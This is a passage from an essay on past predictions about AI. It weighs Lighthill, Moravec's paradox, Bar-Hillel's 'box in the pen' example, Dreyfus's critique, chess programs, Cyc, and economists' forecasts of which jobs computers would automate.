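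Work on hands and eyes had been especially discouraging. Robots of the period moved coloured blocks around a table, and needed a lot of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes. Lighthill wrote that the coordination engineers were struggling to achieve was similar to what an octopus can learn. Some able researchers now saw "negligible hope of approaching human levels", and most people who studied general problem-solving programs had concluded that they could not realistically expect highly general systems in the twentieth century.

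Other scientists expected machines with general intelligence much sooner. Some wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, or that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser describes, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32 per cent within 50. The remaining 42 per cent, who thought it would take longer, did best, since no such machine existed when the 50 years ended in 2022.

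In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate on the report at the Royal Institution in London. It billed the programme as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. Three scientists answered him: John McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh University's work on machine intelligence.

In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy did not promise a general robot. He planned to say that making machines as intelligent as people might take a long time, and to ask why anyone should declare failure after 25 years. He thought AI researchers studied chess for the same reason that geneticists studied fruit flies, and he planned to ask whether Lighthill would prefer to do genetics on elephants. These are good reasons to fund the research, but they don't refute Lighthill's forecast for the twentieth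 century. McCarthy's own forecasts were hard to prove wrong. In 1978 a reporter quoted him as saying that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away".

McCarthy gave a better answer in a written reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill had praised an automatic system that landed large aircraft more safely than human pilots, and pointed out that its makers had used conventional engineering. McCarthy replied that this system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. Airports provided these for aircraft, as railway companies provided track for locomotives. He said that to land on an unprepared dirt strip, the system would need AI to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from a road and avoid any cows.

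Michie's group had a robot called Freddy that did not need such careful preparation. One of its builders wrote in *The Versatile Assembly Program* that someone would tip the parts of a wooden toy car out of a box, and Freddy had to find and assemble them using vision and touch. The Unimate could not have done this, because it depended on each door handle arriving in the same place. But Freddy worked at a table with kits that its programmers had chosen, a much easier setting than a stranger's kitchen. Michie recalled in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990) that when Lighthill visited in 1972, he asked to see the robot but did not want anyone to operate it.

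*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) recounts how funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. Martin Lam, whose article Michie was answering, did not think belief in Lighthill's forecast had made it come true, since so much AI research went on in other countries. Michie objected that Britain had lost some of its best young researchers. He was right to count that as a harm done by the report, but Lam had the better argument about the forecast, because American and Japanese laboratories kept working and had not built a general-purpose robot by 2000 either.

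Lighthill's forecast for the twentieth century therefore held. His word "mirage" has no date and is too vague to score. He was less accurate about some narrower tasks. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". That held for a time, but by the late 1990s machines were reading handwritten cheques and postal addresses. Their makers had trained them on many examples, a method that Lighthill thought would work for speech only with very small vocabularies.

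### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known description of this pattern in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. The observation that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox.

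Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain evolved for these skills. Seeing feels easy only because we never notice the huge amount of work the brain does. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. On this account, we find it difficult because we are not yet very good at it, so a machine does not have to be very good to match us.

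The British mathematician I. J. Good had a similar idea in 1962, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Good thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but one that could grow up to be Isaac Newton would cost only slightly more than the baby machine. He wrongly guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

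The evidence for the paradox is weaker than its fame suggests, because people notice the surprising cases. Machines were slow to write good novels, which people also find hard, and a cheap thermostat can tell warm from cold, which people also find easy, but nobody calls these cases a paradox. To test the claim properly, someone would have to list tasks without knowing how machines had done on them, and then check whether the ones that are easy for people were the hard ones for machines.

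How long ago an ability evolved also doesn't always predict how hard it is for machines to copy. Vision is far older than language, and language is far older than mathematics. If older abilities were always harder to copy, machines should have mastered mathematics first and vision last. They did do arithmetic first, but by the mid-2010s they could recognise objects in photographs about as well as people, several years before they could hold a good conversation or prove theorems that interested mathematicians.

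Another explanation is that AI models learn from examples, and some skills leave many more examples than others. People have written down an enormous amount of what they think and photographed much of what they see, but they have hardly ever recorded what their fingers feel when they button a shirt. In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and argued that robots had nothing comparable to learn from. The two explanations suggest different futures, because if Goldberg is right, companies can narrow the gap by collecting more data, and copying skills that took a billion years to evolve need not take nearly as long.

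Despite its faults, the paradox would have improved the forecasts that AI researchers made in a 2016 survey. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, they expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best people by the middle of 2021, and to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a very difficult American undergraduate mathematics contest, in 2051. No robot met the laundry date. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student scored 90.

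### Robots in factories and homes

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Most do a fixed job in surroundings that engineers have arranged to suit them. Robots meant to adapt to their surroundings are far less common. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and many of those went to laboratories and shows.

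One of the longest factory trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its machines had spent eleven months there loading sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. This was useful work on a real production line, but the robots did the same task in the same place every day, as the Unimate did with door handles, so the trial gives little evidence of how they would cope anywhere else.

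In April 2025, Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, tested robots in homes that were not in their training data. The robots used a model called π0.5, which was trained on data that included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. When told to clean the kitchen or bedroom, the robots put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket, and they often recovered when something went wrong. The company acknowledged that the model still made mistakes in deciding what to do and in carrying it out.

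Longer chores are much harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest organised by Stanford researchers, programs controlled a robot through 50 household activities in simulated homes. The winner scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished chores. One reason is that each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. A robot that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step chore without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, that rises to about 82 per cent.

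Companies also use people to make up for what robots can't yet do. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, it offered to have a remote worker guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. A tidy room would not necessarily mean that the robot could tidy it alone.

Simon's forecast that hands would take longer than thinking has held. His implied deadline of 1985 was far too early for both, and he was wrong to group eyes with hands, since machines learned to recognise objects before they could do much of what he meant by thinking. Legs have also improved faster than hands, and companies now sell robots that can climb stairs. But at the end of 2026, when AI models can do research in mathematics, people still do nearly all of the world's plumbing, nursing and housework.

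## Were the early critics of AI right that it would fail for want of common sense?

Simon expected machines to master thinking long before manual work. Between 1960 and 1972, several critics replied that thinking would be hard too, because reading even a children's story takes common sense, and nobody knew how to give that to a computer. They wrote mostly about translation and chess, and it is now fairly clear how their predictions in those fields turned out.

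### The box in the pen

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the story made the front pages of major American newspapers and raised hopes that computers would soon translate well without human help.

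The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel doubted from early on that computers could translate accurately without human help, and he recommended less ambitious aims. He recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person working on machine translation full time. By 1958 there were about 250 (Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger 2024, *Machine Translation*). Time's *Translation Trouble* reported on an article in which he gave up all hope for literary works and turned to technical prose instead. In his best-known case, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he called the aim "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable future".

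Bar-Hillel's example was a story about a boy named John, who looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. The difficult sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages have a different word for each. English readers immediately understand that the sentence means a playpen, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

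He considered two replies, one of them from Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver suggested that a computer could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by examining enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. John's story doesn't mention the size of anything. A program that looked only for related words nearby would find "inkstand" and choose the writing pen, which is right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen".

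The other reply was to give the computer the knowledge it lacked. Bar-Hillel said that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Nobody could enter every fact people know, because there is no end to them. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People work these facts out when they need them. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might do so too, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it draw the right inference at the right moment.

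He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But if they occur at all, a person has to check the machine's work. He therefore recommended that machines produce drafts and human "post-editors" correct them.

He also warned against judging progress by how many possibilities a program had eliminated. A twenty-word Russian sentence might start with tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles all but four of the words, and each of those four still has three possible translations, 81 versions (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) are left. The program has eliminated nearly all the versions, but the last four words may be the ones that need common sense. Bar-Hillel thought that the final 20 per cent of the job would take many times the effort of the first 80 per cent. In 1962 he went further and wrote that unaided machine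 translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

### How translation programs came to handle such sentences

For decades, events supported his view. In 1966 an official American committee found that no one had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation, as Muehlhauser recounts.

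The programs of that period relied on dictionaries and grammatical rules that people had written by hand. Chen (2023), in *Trust, understanding, and machine translation*, describes how developers of such programs tend to write exceptions to the rules, then exceptions to the exceptions, until nobody can keep track of the logic. Centrone and colleagues illustrate another weakness with the sentences "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." Systran, a rule-based program in wide use since the 1960s, translated each sentence in isolation, so it could not use the football as a clue and might well translate "her duck" into French as a bird belonging to her.

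From the late 1980s researchers increasingly replaced rules with statistics. They gave programs millions of sentences with human translations, and the programs estimated how likely each translation of a word was, given the words around it. In an invented example from Centrone and colleagues, when "football" appears near "duck", the program gives a 90 per cent chance that "duck" is a verb. This method is close to what Weaver had suggested, and it resolves many ambiguities that seem to need knowledge of the world. It helps less with the inkstand example, because both sentences contain the same words.

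Neural translation, which replaced statistical translation in the 2010s, can take into account how words fit together. Most current models use a method called attention.

1. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, which also reflects the word's position in the text.
2. It compares "pen" with every other word in the passage and gives each of them a weight. The weights add up to one.
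3. It takes a weighted average of the information from those words and uses it to update the numbers for "pen".
4. It repeats this many times, so that the numbers for "pen" come to depend on the whole passage.

During training, a computer adjusts millions or billions of settings in the model to make its predictions of the text more accurate. If people often write about toys in playpens and almost never about boxes inside biros, the settings can come to reflect that, even though nobody tells the model how big a toy box is.

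At first, translation models showed only weak common sense. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2020 on Chinese sentences that take common sense to translate. One Chinese pattern can mean either "repair the legs of the table" or "the leg that repairs the table". If "hammer" replaces "leg", the second reading becomes the sensible one. The researchers wrote 600 such pairs of sentences and gave two models a right and a wrong translation of each sentence. The better model chose the right translation 60.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In 69 per cent of the pairs it got exactly one of the two sentences right, as a model would if it chose the same reading for both.

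This model was small and learned from nine million pairs of sentences. Its accuracy was still rising as the researchers added more, and they guessed that it would keep rising. Liu, Wang and colleagues later confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that translation models improve when they can draw on knowledge from earlier training on general text.

Commercial translation programs improved too, but unevenly. Since 2016, the computer scientist Ernest Davis has collected easy sentences that they mistranslate. For the March 2023 edition of *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023), he asked six programs to put "The soup is hot because it contains jalapenos" into Spanish, and five chose the word for a high temperature. In another sentence, Henry sits between Marie and the stage and blocks her view. Every program Davis could test wrote that Henry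 had blocked his own view. Davis looked for failures on purpose, so his list doesn't show how often the programs went wrong, and he found that they had improved steadily over the years.

Newer models can also work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, an ambiguous Chinese sentence about a hunter. It wrote down one reading, went back over it and considered another. This one example doesn't measure how often models do this, but it shows the kind of inference that Bar-Hillel said nobody had a serious proposal for.

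The leading chatbots now translate the story of John's box correctly. That proves little by itself, since the sentence is famous and their training data must contain many discussions of it. But people also use the same models every day to translate and explain documents written after the models were trained. This is better evidence, because the results would be full of absurdities if the models could not use everyday knowledge.

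Bar-Hillel's forecast for the "foreseeable future" held for about half a century. His claims about any imaginable program and about machines never approaching human translators both failed. He was right that the machines of 1960 lacked common sense and that good translation needs it. But he wrongly thought the lack would last, because the only remedy he considered was for people to supply the facts themselves. Language models have picked up something like his universal encyclopedia by learning to predict text.

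### Situations the programmer did not foresee

Mortimer Taube, an American librarian, attacked AI in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961). He argued, among other things, that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem ruled out intelligent machines. The theorem implies that any consistent system of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Muehlhauser objects that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, and that Taube never explains why a machine could not be.

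Taube also argued that translation takes intuition, because the words of two languages do not match one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. The first claim is true, but he gave little support for the second beyond another appeal to Gödel's theorem, and his prediction about translation failed.

A more careful version of the argument appeared three years later in Fortune. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, asked leading researchers what computers would be able to do. The psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out that we expect human decision makers to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances. He thought a computer could be counted on only in situations its programmer had anticipated. He worried that people would hand over social and military decisions to machines that were reliable only for technical ones.

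Burck took a similar view of creative writing. He reasoned that to make a computer write like Shakespeare, someone would have to work out exactly what makes Shakespeare so good and then turn it into detailed rules. He thought the program would probably be several times as long as Shakespeare's works, and that writing it might take more talent than Shakespeare had.

Both men assumed that a program can do something well only if a person has first understood how to do it. Burck's own article contains a counterexample. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that remembered past positions and adjusted how it judged new ones, and by 1964 it consistently beat him. Samuel still insisted that people would have to be smarter than their machines to instruct them. But he had needed to understand how a program could learn draughts, not how to play better than he already did.

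Neisser's claim was true of nearly all programs in 1964 and is still true of most payroll software, but it is no longer true of computers in general. Chatbots handle requests their developers never thought of, and they write passable sonnets although no one has ever programmed the rules for a good sonnet. It is less certain that people can rely on them in unexpected situations, which was Neisser's main concern.

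The optimists Burck interviewed did no better. Samuel thought that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. It took about three times that long. Marvin Minsky of MIT said that a machine capable of reasonable conversation might arrive in ten years, in five with hard work, or never "if we loaf", which is too vague a forecast to score.

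### Dreyfus on context and know-how

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, made the most thorough case against early AI. In 1965 the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, published his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had early success with simple chemical reactions and concluded that they would soon make gold. He expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

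AI programs of the time stored facts as separate statements and applied explicit rules to them. Dreyfus argued that people instead have a sense of the whole situation before they attend to any particular fact, and that this sense guides them to the facts that matter. Someone who reads that John's toy box was in the pen never thinks of a writing pen, so they don't have to rule it out by size. People can also act on a vague remark without first working out everything it might mean. If a friend at dinner says "Could you get the door?", most guests would go and answer it without considering other meanings.

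Dreyfus thought that much of what people know is know-how, which they can't put into words. A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to say how. A physicist could write down equations for balancing a bicycle, but the cyclist doesn't solve them, and learning them would not help a beginner much.

In his book, Dreyfus also argued that more rules could never fill the gap. A rule such as "stay near the person you are talking to" has exceptions, so anyone who uses it has to recognise what kind of situation they are in. If recognising the situation takes another rule, that rule will have exceptions too, and so on without end. Dreyfus said people escape this regress because they are always in a situation already, with a body, needs and a culture that make some things stand out, rather than starting from bare facts.

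Some researchers in the field had noticed the same difficulty. Burck quotes Neisser and the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who wrote that when people recognise a pattern, the basis of their judgement is often "too complex to be specified explicitly". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer. In remarks that Muehlhauser reprints, he imagined a machine that dealt naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", in which no one could easily describe what any single component did.

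Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, accusing him of misdescribing the programs he criticised and misunderstanding the technology. The second charge has some merit, because a program may fail when the method is hopeless, the computer is too slow, or nobody has worked on the problem for long enough, and it takes technical knowledge to tell which. But Muehlhauser, who went back to the 1965 report, found that AI researchers hardly responded to its arguments and often misrepresented them when they did. The best-known example is what Dreyfus said about chess.

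### Chess as a test of intelligence

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, and that computers would discover an important theorem and write music of real beauty. He told Burck in 1964 that he stood by the forecast. In Burck's article, Samuel said that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice.

Chess mattered to AI researchers because many of them believed that whatever made people good at it also made them good at everything else, so anyone who discovered the principles behind great chess could apply them to other problems. Muehlhauser quotes a later history of the field, according to which someone should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

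Dreyfus reported in 1965 that chess programs were still very poor, and that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one of them. He thought they played badly because they could only "count out", his term for working through particular moves, and there were far too many moves to count. In his view, a strong player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, without being aware of how, and only then counts out.

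In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, to the delight of his opponents in AI. But Dreyfus had been describing the programs of 1965, and he was a weak player. His defeat proved only that programs had improved since then, not that one was about to become world champion. The ten years in which Simon had predicted a program would win the title ended that same year, and no program was close.

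The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further than Dreyfus. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that programs able to beat anyone at chess "will not be exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence, and one might decline a game, saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. It could not discuss poetry or chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had developed with grandmasters.

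Deep Blue's speed alone would not have been enough. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly 3,000 trillion, which would have taken Deep Blue about 160 days. Lighthill expected this combinatorial explosion to defeat general problem solvers. But a chess program can safely skip most of the sequences. Once it has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case this leaves about 2 × 35⁵ sequences, or 105 million, which Deep Blue could have examined in about half a second.

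Hofstadter's prediction failed because a machine could win at chess without general intelligence, though he was right that nobody had a machine with general intelligence in 1997. The optimists who had hoped that chess would lead them to general intelligence were wrong for the same reason. Simon's forecast also failed, because it came true thirty years late.

Dreyfus was right that chess programs were much further from mastery than Simon supposed, but they eventually mastered the game without zeroing in on promising moves as people do. Later, computers learned to do that too. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and became so good at judging which moves were promising that it beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions.

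### How well does Dreyfus's case stand up?

The most detailed assessment of Dreyfus's predictions is favourable. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared his report with four other famous cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name. The proposal came from experts with a sensible plan, but its predictions were wildly wrong. Dreyfus did much better, though he was an outsider with no background in computing.

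He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and it did. He had noticed that AI research tended to go through a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues also credit him with good reasons, since ambiguity and context gave programmers as much trouble as he said they would. Muehlhauser came to much the same conclusion after reading the report. (Some people think that Dreyfus simply said no to everything, in which case being right in 1965 was no great achievement.)

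He went wrong by taking the argument too far. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers had beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and could translate most passages well enough to follow, and they have become much more capable since.

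How badly this counts against Dreyfus depends on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser thinks he used the phrase loosely, for computers running the kind of program people wrote in the 1960s. Armstrong and colleagues see no reason to accept softer readings that came later. The remark about non-digital automata is hard to explain on Muehlhauser's reading, because someone who objected only to a style of programming would have asked for a different style. It is fairest to score two predictions separately. Dreyfus's prediction that hand-written rules would not produce general intelligence has held, but his prediction that digital computers were near their limit failed.

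Shannon's guess has proved more accurate. The neural networks behind today's AI models resemble the machine he imagined, in that groups of components share each job and few components do anything easy to describe. But the networks run as programs on digital chips, so engineers did not have to build a new type of computer for them. Turing had pointed out that a digital computer with enough speed and storage can imitate other machines.

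### Cyc and the attempt to write common sense down

In the early 1980s many AI researchers decided that programs had failed because they knew too little. Japan announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was scornful in a 1983 review for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that believers in unlimited AI had to assume that people can put all human knowledge into words, which he did not believe.

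American companies responded to the Japanese project by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project there called Cyc, from "encyclopedia", to do what Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. His staff would write down the things that everyone knows and encyclopedias leave out, such as that people stop buying things after they die. They would use a logical language so that a program could draw conclusions from what they wrote.

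A program of this kind could deal with John's toy box in a few steps, given suitable entries.

1. A thing that is inside a container is smaller than the container.
2. A toy box is usually at least 30 centimetres wide.
3. A writing pen is about one centimetre wide, and a playpen about a metre.
4. The box therefore can't be inside a writing pen but can be inside a playpen.

But each entry has exceptions. An umbrella can be in a bag with its handle sticking out, a doll's toy box may be two centimetres wide, and in a fairy tale a box can be in anything. Cyc's engineers divided its knowledge into thousands of separate contexts, so that vampires could exist in *Dracula* but not in the real Transylvania. People still had to write the entries for each context, and the program still had to find the few relevant ones among millions.

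Lenat wrongly expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading ordinary text. The project lasted four decades, took about 2,000 person-years of work and accumulated some 30 million statements and rules. It found paying customers, including a large hospital that used it to search patient records, and it could show the reasoning behind its answers, which language models still do unreliably. But it never came close to general common sense. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few months before Lenat died in 2023, had much more common sense than Cyc and had learned it largely from text.

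Cyc is the best evidence that Dreyfus was right about rules. Until Cyc, one could answer his 1965 report by saying that nobody had made a serious effort to write common sense down. The evidence is not conclusive, since a larger project or a better logical language might have done more, but few researchers now want to try.

### Did learning from data answer Dreyfus?

Centrone and colleagues use "Dreyfus' Challenge" to mean getting a machine to grasp words in context as people do. They think language models have largely met it, at least judging by behaviour. In their view, training on vast amounts of text gives a model a rough substitute for understanding a problem as a whole, which earlier programs were designed to work without.

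Dreyfus's supporters can take this as a victory. Researchers made progress when they stopped writing rules, and the models that succeeded take the whole context into account, as he said people do. The models' knowledge is also a little like know-how, because nobody can extract it as a list of statements.

Dreyfus was wrong to argue that no system of formal rules could reproduce intelligent behaviour, whether or not people could recognise the rules as their own thoughts. A language model is a neural network, which is a set of rules for multiplying and adding numbers that a digital computer follows exactly. The regress he described does not arise, because the same arithmetic processes a sentence and its context together, so the model needs no further rule to identify the situation.

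In a new introduction to his book in 1992, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoided his objections to explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies, needs and desires. This prediction was clearer than most of those he made in 1965. It held for a time for work with words, but models with no body now hold conversations, translate novels and prove theorems. It has held so far for physical skills, at which robots still lag far behind people.

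## Which jobs did economists think were safe because they needed flexibility?

Dreyfus argued that people know a lot that they cannot put into words, and so cannot write into a program. Around 2000, a group of economists used a similar idea to explain which jobs computers were changing. American firms that bought computers were also hiring more graduates. Economists called this "skill-biased technical change", but critics pointed out that the label did not explain anything.

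### Routine and nonroutine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) analyzed tasks rather than whole jobs. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit, programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code. Driving in city traffic counted as nonroutine, even for a commuter who took the same road every morning, because nobody could program it.

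The economists' examples of routine work were record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service, sorting and repetitive assembly. Nonroutine thinking included testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people and selling. Truck driving and janitorial work were nonroutine manual tasks. The economists expected computers to replace people in routine work, make people more productive at nonroutine thinking, and have little effect on truck driving or janitorial work.

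In their model, people and computers can do routine work interchangeably, but only people can do nonroutine work. Output is Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ, where R and N are the amounts of routine and nonroutine work that people do, C is the work that computers do, and β is the weight of nonroutine work. If β is a half, output is the square root of the product of total routine work and nonroutine work. With 50 units of each and no computers, output is 50. If computers add 150 units of routine work, output rises to 100. An extra unit of nonroutine work is then worth twice as much as before, and an extra unit of routine work half as much, so people who can switch to nonroutine work have a reason to.

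Autor and colleagues tested this on American data from 1960 to 1998. Government examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations by watching people work, and the economists picked five of the ratings to represent different kinds of task. They put each rating on a percentile scale, with the 1960 average set at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for managing and dealing with people rose by 11.5 points and that for analysis by 6.8. Routine thinking fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3. Both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s, when few firms had computers. Their model could account for about 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards graduates after 1970.

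Industries with a lot of routine work in 1960 adopted more computers, as the model predicted, but the amount of routine work explained only about a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries. The rating for routine manual work actually measured finger dexterity, and its examples included packing eggs and fruit. Few machines of the time could have packed mixed produce by following rules, and such work is still hard for robots.

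The model described those four decades well, but it is less useful for forecasting. It defines nonroutine work as whatever programmers cannot yet write rules for, so it offers no way to predict which tasks will become programmable next, or whether machines will become able to do nonroutine tasks without such rules. One of the economists' examples of nonroutine work, reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, was already going out of date, because banks had machines that could often do it.

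The economists knew that computers might become able to do more. They wrote that tasks needing flexibility, creativity and general problem-solving "do not (yet)" suit computers, and mentioned in a footnote that neural networks were under development. They gave these networks little attention because the technology had played little part in the previous few decades.

### Knowing more than we can tell

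The economists quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi for the idea that people cannot state the rules they follow. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was driving, which nobody learns by studying the theory of the motor car. In 2014 David Autor named this idea Polanyi's paradox.

Polanyi's argument implies that some jobs are safe only if a programmer has to write the rules, which Neisser and Burck had also assumed in 1964. Autor recognised this in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, and described machine learning as an attempt to infer the rules from human examples. He still thought that the difficulties of automating tasks that need adaptability, common sense and creativity "remain immense". That has held for physical work, but within a decade chatbots were writing and conversing fluently.

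Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, David Autor's co-authors on the 2003 paper, made the most famous prediction of this kind in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They expected people to keep their advantage in "expert thinking", meaning solving problems that have no routine solution, and "complex communication", such as persuading and explaining. They granted that the boundary between people and computers moves as computer scientists make progress, but they thought it would keep moving in the same direction, making these two skills even more important.

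They also pointed out that no one had yet programmed a machine to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl of fruit, which a four-year-old can do. Another of their examples was driving in traffic, where a truck driver takes in a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. They wrote that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what a driver does when turning left across oncoming traffic (in a country that drives on the right).

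### The 47 per cent

Nine years later, Frey and Osborne (2013), an economist and a machine learning researcher at Oxford, argued in *The Future of Employment* that the line between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer marked the limits of what machines could do. They wrote that with enough data, it was already possible to automate almost any task unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks.

"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, said machines were unlikely to replace people over "the next decade or two" in work that depended heavily on any of three abilities. The first was perception and manipulation, such as finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered room. The others were creative intelligence and social intelligence, which includes negotiating, persuading and caring for people.

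They then estimated how likely each of 702 American occupations was to be automatable.

1. They and a group of machine learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, or 0 if it could not.
2. They took nine ratings of every occupation from a government database, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, to stand for the three bottlenecks.
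3. An algorithm learned how the ratings related to the 70 marks, and gave every occupation a score f.
4. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turned each score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a score of 1.3 gives about 79 per cent, their figure for drivers of heavy trucks.

Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of automation above 70 per cent as "high risk", and these employed 47 per cent of American workers. They said this was an estimate of what technology could do over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", not of how many jobs would be lost. A case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, credits their paper with reviving a worldwide debate about automation. In that debate, people often took the 47 per cent as a forecast of lost jobs.

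The 47 per cent figure depends heavily on the cut-off. It includes all carpenters, at 72 per cent, but no hotel maids, at 69 per cent.

The researchers checked the algorithm by training it on half of the marked occupations and testing it on the rest. Given one occupation marked 1 and another marked 0, it ranked them correctly about nine times in ten. That is good evidence that the marks followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct, because most of the machines did not exist yet. In one case the marks look better than the algorithm. The researchers had marked waiters as not automatable, while the algorithm gave them a 94 per cent chance of automation, and restaurants still employ millions of them.

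The nine ratings also measured flexibility poorly. Only one, how often someone works in a cramped space, measured how unpredictable the surroundings are. Roofers must cope with rotten boards, odd angles and wind, but they don't often work in cramped spaces, and they were rated 90 per cent likely to be automated. Finger dexterity counted here as an obstacle to automation, although Autor and colleagues had used it to measure the work that machines would take over.

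### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the best-known reply, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, and that most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate. A bookkeeper may spend the morning entering invoices, which a computer can do, and the afternoon persuading a colleague to explain a missing receipt.

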